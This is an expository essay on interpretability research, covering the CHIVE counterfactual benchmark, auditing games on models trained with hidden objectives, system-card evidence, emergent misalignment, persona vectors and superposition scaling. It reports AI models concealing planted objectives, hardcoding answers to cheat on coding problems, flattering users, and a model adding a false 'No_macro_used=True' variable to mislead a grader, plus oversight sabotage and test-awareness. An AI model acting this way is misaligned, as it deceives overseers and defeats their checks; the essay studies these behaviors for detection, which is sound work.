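Researchers can measure how much an interpretability tool improves predictions over those made from the text alone. They give two predictors the same questions about a model, with answers known from experiments, and let only one read the model's activations. The difference between their scores is the tool's uplift.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability tools with predictors that lack them, using odd responses that language models gave to mostly real user prompts. Each question asks whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the response, so the comparison tests counterfactual simulatability.

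### How CHIVE produces its questions

Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Sample: the model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30 percent of them. For each behavior, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to recognize it.
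3. Investigate: an AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. Verify: a judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops the poorly supported cases.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

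```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Called with 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the range as ending at or near "max", for example as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names had misled Gemma, and tested this idea and several others:

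| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range | "This edit matters" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% | True |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% | True |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% | Left out |
| A comment explains both parameters | 73% | False |
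| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The last column applies the rule that Karvonen and colleagues use to turn experiments into test questions. Each question is a claim that an edit changes the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out experiments with changes in between. The wide gap is necessary because 30 responses give only a rough measurement. If a behavior occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 has a standard deviation of about 13 points from chance alone.

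Only these measured changes count as correct answers. The agent also explains each behavior, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong. For the random-number function, the agent rejected the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, even though asking Gemma to point out bugs halved the error rate.

False claims come from hypotheses the agent considered worth testing, so a predictor can't dismiss them as silly. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that failed to replicate. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true.

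### Three ways to read an activation

The predictors are AI agents, which use Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments. Each one reads the original prompt, the model's response and one claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. Some also have a tool that reads the model's activations, which they can call up to five times.

One of the tools is an SAE. The agent chooses up to 32 token positions per call and receives the labels of the 15 most active latents at each position.

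Another is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of a second model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they change its activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is an activation from the model under study. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can handle activations of very different sizes. They trained oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification and guessing the words before or after the activation.

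A correct answer from an oracle doesn't show that it has read anything from the activation beyond the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct that text from the activation and then answer from it. In that case, a predictor that already has the text gains nothing from the oracle.

The third tool, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One of them, V, turns an activation into a written description, and the other, R, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes

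‖h − R(V(h))‖²

An NLA, like an SAE, can be scored by its reconstruction error, but it uses a few paragraphs of text in place of a list of latents. The NLAs trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, and the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's description included a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers found that broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and that statements are more reliable when they recur at several neighboring tokens.

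### No uplift from any tool

For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues report the following AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for the 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering. Karvonen and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of token positions per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still provided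 no uplift.

The tools didn't help, and this doesn't seem to be because the transcript already contained the answer. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before responding, the predictor had an AUC of 0.87 using the transcript alone. On the claims it was unsure about, its AUC was only 0.78, and the tools still didn't help. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

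Karvonen and colleagues compared only tools that read activations. They excluded methods that steer the model or patch its activations, because an agent that could use them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the intervention methods described earlier.

### What the readings leave out

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma wrote that the expression "*&a5", an artifact of software that reconstructs source code from a compiled program, was a trick to prevent compiler optimization. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same explanation for the expression without the surrounding code. After reading the transcript, Opus estimated 0.25. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization but never reconstructed code, which suggested a memorized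 association. Opus raised its estimate to 0.72, and Gemma did give the same explanation.

In another case, the NLA made Opus's prediction worse. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The user had not named a channel, but "xqc" was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. From the transcript alone, Opus estimated a 0.56 probability that changing this default would change Gemma's choice, and it did change. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given this description, Opus lowered its estimate to 0.32.

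Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because their outputs describe the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. For each of 479 true claims, they had a judge model search the NLA descriptions for any statement that the edited part of the prompt causes the behavior. It found one for only 3 claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims, but also for 30 percent of false ones. Adding these hints to the forecasts made from the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001.

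The random-number function shows why a description without this connection is of limited use. The NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names mattered. But the description would have been the same if Gemma had got this idea from the rest of the animation script. Only the experiment that removed the script ruled out that possibility.

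Predictors with tools tended to conclude that an edit would have no effect, perhaps because they rarely found a stated cause. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims.

In Joshi and colleagues' terms, reading activations on one prompt gives evidence of an association, while the questions in CHIVE are about the effects of a change. Activations from a single prompt may not contain the answers, and researchers may need the weights or a circuit to find them. Karvonen and colleagues also consider it possible that the activations do contain the answers, and that better tools, or agents that use the tools better, could extract them.

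### Finding a trait that someone has planted

The same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and investigators try to discover it. In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

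Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents, so this is not a clean test of interpretability.

Later experiments replaced the teams with AI agents, which lets researchers add or remove one tool at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents with an SAE succeeded when the SAE's training text included the invented documents, but failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments, agents with an NLA discovered the objective without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The researchers had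 extended the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favors tools that supply it.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the oracle matched or beat the best method that had no access to the model's internals.

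In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a wider range of models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

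With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without reading activations. It had another language model write a variety of text openings, which the model under study then continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The two next-best tools also worked without access to the model's internals.

Interpretability tools helped with some models but not others. The easiest models to investigate were those trained on documents describing their behavior, with relatively mild training against confessing. On these models, access to internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered success by three to four points on average. One reason is that the agents often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example,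 one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE returned latents for the format of such problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The positive results from auditing games are therefore less consistent than the contrast with CHIVE might suggest, but the two still differ. A planted trait can put something into the activations that is absent from the prompt. If a model trained to keep the word "tree" secret represents trees while greeting a user, the word stands out in its activations, but an agent that reads only the greeting cannot find it. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, where every predictor can see it. Predictors must decide which of many visible details matters, and the tools rarely help with this.

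Planted traits may also be unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues' finding that training a model on a narrow topic leaves clear traces in its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used secret-word models whose training data were 90 percent general conversation, partly to avoid this problem, and their oracle still did better than the other interpretability methods. This suggests that the traces aren't the whole explanation. Asking CHIVE's kind of question about models with planted traits could help show whether the kind of question or the origin of the trait matters more. If the tools could name a hidden trait but not predict which edits would suppress it, the kind of question would matter more.

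### Tool readings in system cards

These comparisons affect how readers should treat system cards, the reports that developers publish about the testing of a new model. Anthropic uses interpretability tools in its system cards to support claims about what a model believed. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the model had to complete a programming task without macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added a variable that read "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading a grader.

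*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a blog post by the CHIVE team about their results, describes two differences between such cases and their own. First, most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a model may more clearly represent something as elaborate as deceiving a grader. Second, a claim about what a model believed isn't directly a claim about what it would have done otherwise.

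But they add that such claims often imply a counterfactual. If a system card states that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check, readers will be reassured only if they infer that the model wouldn't have bypassed it if it had considered that wrong. The CHIVE team conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now, and that developers should ideally check them with interventions. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone. In the macro example, a reader who saw the macro next to the false variable might well have suspected deception without an NLA.

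The same comparison applies when researchers use a tool to generate hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of NLAs. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. For every behavior, each model included the reported cause in its first three hypotheses in at least 60 percent of attempts. The investigators could have thought of these causes without the NLA, though it may still have helped them choose among the possibilities.

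In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Sam Marks, who supervised the CHIVE project, calls the project a fair test that interpretability tools could have passed. He also thinks the tools are most valuable where experiments on prompts are hard to run. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because the scenario looks like a test, and it is very difficult to write a scenario that offers an opportunity for such harm and still seems real.

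Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. They predicted that signs of this suspicion in the NLA's descriptions would be more common on tests than in ordinary use, and less common after they rewrote the tests to look realistic. Both predictions were broadly correct, even where the model almost never mentioned being tested. However, a person can also tell that a multiple-choice chemistry question looks like a test. Showing what the NLA adds would require comparing its descriptions with the judgments of someone who sees only the prompts.

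### Training models to predict their own behavior

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B their own responses and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about prompt edits, using between 36,000 and 41,000 claims per model. On experiments outside the training data, both models became much better at predicting their own behavior and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

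The training also improved predictions on a kind of question it didn't target. A user describes a personal conflict, asks who is to blame and adds an opinion, and the model has to predict whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. After training, it predicted one in 82 percent of the cases where removing the opinion changed the verdict, and in 9 percent of the cases where it didn't.

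Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that these models had learned to observe their own workings. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. The models had apparently learned what Qwen or Llama tends to do, which another model can learn too. Other researchers had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models in a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ.

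Like the answers of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's oracle, a correct yes or no predicts the effect of an edit without explaining it, and someone has to think of the edit before asking about it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write out the causes of their behavior and the experiments that support them. They gave these explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest predictors, but the strongest did worse with them than with the transcript alone, because the trained models confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

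## Predicting changes during training and across model sizes

Nearly all the tests so far used networks with fixed weights. Training changes the weights, so an explanation that is right about a network may be wrong after further training. The progress measures for grokking followed a network through training, but researchers needed the finished network to calculate them, and developers would rather have a forecast before training starts.

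Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, shows how useful such a forecast could be. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about other subjects. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Most of this behavior disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Someone who knew only that the dataset contained insecure code would have had little reason to expect the model to behave this way on other subjects.

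### Trait directions

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed to anticipate such changes with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find the direction:

1. Write two contrasting prompts, one that tells the model to be evil and one that tells it to be harmless.
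2. Collect the model's answers to ordinary questions under both prompts. With 20 questions and five phrasings, this gives 100 answers for each side.
3. Have a judge model score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail on either.
4. Average the residual-stream activations at one layer over the remaining answers on each side, and subtract one average from the other.

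The difference is the persona vector v. All the data used in these four steps is fitting data, and none of it comes from the fine-tuning dataset whose effect the researcher wants to forecast.

To score a training example, the researcher compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, quote the formula from the paper by Chen and colleagues:

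score = vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the question, y is the training answer, y′ is the model's own answer, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. As an invented example, suppose the question is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet. The training answer is to keep the cash, with a projection of 5.0 onto the evil direction, and the model's own answer is to return it, with a projection of 1.5. The score is the difference, 3.5. If the model would already have said to keep the cash, the model would learn little from the example, and subtracting the second term would bring the score close to zero. The dataset's score is the average over all its examples.

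*Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. According to the paper, fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector points along the evil direction, the trait will increase on every subject, including those not covered in training.

Kowal and colleagues derive the formula above from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. An exact calculation needs the gradient of the loss (how the loss responds to small changes in each weight) and the Hessian, a huge matrix that describes how the gradient changes. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, ignore how the weights link one input's activations to another's, and use the difference between two activations in place of a gradient. Any of these approximations could make the forecast wrong.

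The score is also in units of activation, not percentages of evil answers, so by itself it can only rank datasets or examples. To forecast that the share of evil answers will rise from 0 to 20 percent, a researcher first has to measure how scores relate to shares in already fine-tuned models.

### Retraining as a test

To test the ranking, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, which contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mathematical mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, trained the model again, and had a judge rate the new model for evil or sycophancy.

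Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. For the evil trait on Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence was the best method on all four datasets. It calculates each example's influence on the trait direction without the shortcuts. The projection score did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many settings, and took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

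These are real forecasts, because retraining could have shown that the top-ranked examples made no difference. But the competing methods all use the model's internals. Someone could also have removed the bad medical advice by reading the datasets, and because half of each dataset was misaligned, that would have helped a great deal.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) makes the missing comparison, but with influence functions instead of persona vectors. The researchers used a rubric to score how wrong and how assertive each training answer was, and these scores correlated somewhat with the influence scores. When they selected data and retrained the models, selecting by influence changed the rate of misalignment more effectively than selecting by the rubric. The most influential examples also differed between models, which the rubric can't capture because it gives an example the same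 score for every model.

This is some of the better evidence that using a model's internals improves a forecast about training. But it explains little, because the researchers found no convincing hypothesis about what the influential examples have in common. Their method is therefore another oracle of the kind Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe.

A related measurement forecasts whether a protective method will work. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares two methods for keeping a model from acquiring a trait from its training data. Before any training, the researchers measured whether the gradient pushed the model toward or away from the trait. With suitable settings, one method reversed a push toward the trait, and this kind of shift recurred across six traits and four models. The other method changed the gradient more diffusely. When the researchers forced the push in either direction, the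 model acquired more or less of the trait, as predicted. But the measurement didn't rank the defenses by strength across settings, and for one trait it was favorable even though the defense failed.

### Forecasting the size from behavior alone

The most precise forecasts of size use no activations at all. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured how often the trait appeared in others. With p for the share of answers that show the trait, they found roughly

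Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 98 percent becomes about 2. On this scale, the results for each pair of domains fall near one straight line, regardless of the model or its training time.

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for a model trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs. If half its medical answers are unsafe, the forecast is that Φ(−0.5), or 31 percent, of its repair answers will be unsafe. If 90 percent of its medical answers are unsafe, the forecast is Φ(−0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28), or about 61 percent.

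Mukherjee and colleagues show 14 lines for training on all layers, and each explains at least 90 percent of the variance in the data used to fit it. To test the lines, they left out one model at a time and forecast its results from the others. The median share of variance explained was then 94 percent for sycophancy and 67 percent for unsafe answers. The share dropped for unsafe answers partly because some models follow a different line from the others. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

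This is a strong baseline, but the developer has to fine-tune the model and measure the trait in one domain before the line can forecast it in another. The projection score from persona vectors is available before any fine-tuning. A natural next test could add that score to the line and check whether forecasts for the omitted model improve.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the forecast depends on which layers the training updates. When they trained only three consecutive layers, the slope for unsafe behavior was lower for the last three than for the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. Training only the late layers can therefore teach a model the narrow behavior while spreading less of it to other subjects. Weight decay and limits on the size of the update hardly changed the slope. The choice of layers also made little difference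 for sycophancy.

*Where is the Mind?* had suggested that persona directions are gateways to behaviors already stored in the weights. If so, steering too late in the network should have no effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct produced the most unsafe answers at a middle layer and far fewer at late ones. However, steering at early layers was also ineffective, which the gateway idea doesn't explain, and earlier studies had shown that steering works best at certain layers.

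### Features found by comparing two models

Persona vectors start from a named trait, whereas *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) finds candidate features by comparing two models. Researchers at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations, ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased. They amplified each of the top 1,000 in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers.

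The most effective, ranked tenth by its increase, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to make a chatbot play a villain. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Its change in activity separated aligned from misaligned models without a single error, but part of this result is built in. They had chosen the latent because it increased in nine of the same models. Their other results differ in how independent they are of that choice:

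| Result for the toxic persona latent | Relation to the fitting data |
|---|---|
| More active in nine models trained on obviously bad data | Used to choose it |
| Amplifying it makes GPT-4o misaligned | Used to choose it |
| Suppressing it reduces misalignment in fine-tuned models | New intervention |
| More active in models trained on subtly bad advice | New models, same subjects |
| More active when only 5 percent of the data is bad | New mixtures |
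| More active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems | New kind of training |

The last two rows come closest to forecasts. In the evaluation, misalignment appeared only when bad data made up 75 percent of the training data for insecure code and 25 percent for health advice. The latent's activity had already risen substantially at 5 percent, when the evaluation score was still zero. Wang and colleagues present this rise as a possible early warning.

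The warning was correct if it meant that more data of the same kind would make a model misaligned. If it meant that the model trained on the 5 percent mixture is misaligned, then either it was a false alarm or 44 questions are too few to find rare bad answers. Someone who had read the training data would also have known about the 5 percent.

The cheating model is more informative. It scored zero on the same evaluation, but other tests showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The latent therefore detected something that the usual questions missed, in a model trained quite differently from those used to select the latent. This is only one model, though, and estimating the false alarm rate would require testing many fine-tuned models that turn out to be harmless.

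The latent's activity can be measured only after fine-tuning, so unlike the projection score, it can detect a change that has happened but can't forecast what an unused dataset will do. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy because they knew which behavior to look for, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing models separated by a short period of training. When they ranked latents on the training data, without the questions that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, but they would have had to recognize the danger from the latents' labels.

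In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data again strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak personas, and steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. This supports the general account across models, but it doesn't show that a feature chosen in one model can be used to predict anything about another. They also searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the features come from such stories, a model pretrained without them should have weaker versions of the features or none at all.

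### A forecast from the first training step

Nadaf chose which activation directions to study before any fine-tuning. The method was to run Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activation had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of these differences. The resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones.

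Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. This matched the explanation's prediction that training would use the subspace. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data, so it may have stayed aligned because it learned little from that data.

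In a separate experiment, Nadaf tested how well the first step of training predicts later changes. For each test question, Nadaf measured a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The gradient gives the change in margin expected from the first update. These predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured up to 375 steps later.

Despite the high correlation, the forecast mainly identified questions on which any training moves the margin. The insecure code and the same code framed as course material both raised the margin, and at the first step ordinary chat data pushed toward misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. When a judge rated the models' actual answers, 1.8 to 5.2 percent were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version, the reverse of what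 Betley and colleagues had found. The correlation would have been almost useless to a developer choosing between the two datasets. All these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

### Why overlap falls as networks widen

A larger model trained from scratch has no earlier version to examine, but a general theory of how features share dimensions could still help us predict its properties. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use superposition to predict how a language model's loss falls as it gets wider, where width m is the number of dimensions in its residual stream.

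Suppose a network represents ν features as unit vectors in m dimensions, with ν much larger than m. The overlap of two features is the dot product of their vectors. For random vectors, the average squared overlap is exactly 1/m. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first vector lies along one axis, the overlap is the second vector's coordinate along that axis. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/m.

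Arranging the vectors carefully hardly helps. The squares of all ν² dot products, including each vector's product with itself, add up to at least ν²/m for any arrangement. The products of vectors with themselves contribute ν, and the other ν(ν − 1) share the rest. Their average is therefore at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 features, this minimum is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000.

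If only feature j is present, the reading for an absent feature i equals the overlap between i and j, so the squared error is that overlap squared. Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the loss. This result depends very little on how common each feature is.

Without superposition, the network would represent its m most common features perfectly and drop the rest. The loss would then depend on how often the dropped features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1), so how fast it falls depends on the data.

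Liu and colleagues checked both cases in small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, where they could control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several very different sets of feature frequencies, except when a few features were far more common than the rest.

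### The test on language models

For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the vector with which the model computes that token's score. They examined four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap of these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with

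L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ covers losses that don't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language itself, and can differ between model families and test texts. The theory requires a to be 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models, another family, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are close to 1 but about two margins of error below it. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53 percent of the width-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50 percent. The theory's exponent of 1 was not fitted to these losses, so the measured values are use-novel evidence for the theory. They are still retrodictions, because researchers had known for years that loss falls as a power of model size, and a theory that implied a very different exponent would probably not have been published.

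The result for overlaps is much weaker evidence than the result for losses. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the token vectors of an untrained model would pass the same check. The check confirms that the vectors are spread out, which the theory requires, but it doesn't distinguish a trained model from a null model.

Other theories predict similar curves. If many parameters do the same job, each with independent noise, averaging them also gives an error that falls as 1/m. Theories in which a network learns separate skills in order of frequency resemble the case without superposition, and they give an exponent of 1 if α is 2. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, which would imply almost no benefit from width. The data are therefore evidence against the separate-skills theories if tokens are the right features, but not if the important features are more abstract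 and have other frequencies.

Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, which further complicates the test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the processing in the layers, and that the exponent should be near 1 only if this part shrinks at a similar rate. Training models of equal depth and different widths would separate the effects of width and depth. Varying the amount of superposition at a fixed width would be an even more direct test, since the theory implies that more superposition should lower the loss.

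For cases they did not test, they expect depth to become the limiting factor above about 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers, and they suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could make smaller models match larger ones. Confirming these predictions would support superposition as a cause of the curve, but would not forecast which features a larger model will contain. It would not settle the dispute about polysemantic neurons either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has to overlap in a space of a few thousand dimensions whether or not each neuron has a single meaning.

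### Following features through training

Predicting individual features requires examining a model during training. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals as training proceeds. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors for traits such as evil and humor from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, though not for all traits. The steering effect for evil reached full strength early, while the effect for humor had barely emerged by the end.

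This timeline is descriptive, but the researchers also obtained a forecast by adding vectors from early checkpoints to the finished chat model, which had since gone through the rest of pretraining and several further stages. The early vectors still produced the intended traits. At the earliest usable checkpoint, a vector's cosine similarity to its final version was only about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it wouldn't have been obvious that such a vector would still work.

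The test shows that a direction persists through training, but it doesn't predict how training will change the behavior. For example, evil and sycophancy became harder to evoke only at the stage when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A researcher could not have predicted that stage from the early vectors.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows many features at once with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, early features detected pieces of words, such as the ending "-ists" in "elitists". Later ones responded to grammatical groups, such as nouns derived from verbs, and this development continued after accuracy on the task had stopped improving. The pattern isn't a forecast, because the dictionary is fitted to the checkpoints it describes, including the last one. It could become one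 if someone used it to predict which features in a different model will gain or lose influence after a given checkpoint.

### A neuron that grows from "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's recursive generalization is a claim about how a single neuron develops. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), Cammarata proposes studying how neurons develop in training, along with their connections.

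A list of what activates the neuron at the end of training can't show that it grew in this order. Checkpoints can. The following invented activations would support the claim:

| Checkpoint | "Riyadh" | "DIY" | "do it yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Late | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The first stage needs careful interpretation, because any neuron that detects "iy" will already respond to "diy". If the neuron developed in stages, it should later respond more strongly to "DIY" than to other words with the same letters, and respond to the full phrase last. If it responded to the phrase first, or if all three responses rose together, the account would be wrong about this neuron.

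A match in one neuron would be weak evidence, because three stages can occur in six orders. Among 60 neurons with three stages each, about ten would match by chance. In a fair test, a labeler would look only at the finished network, divide each neuron's activating inputs into groups, and write down the order in which the groups should have appeared. Someone else would then run the earlier checkpoints to check that order.

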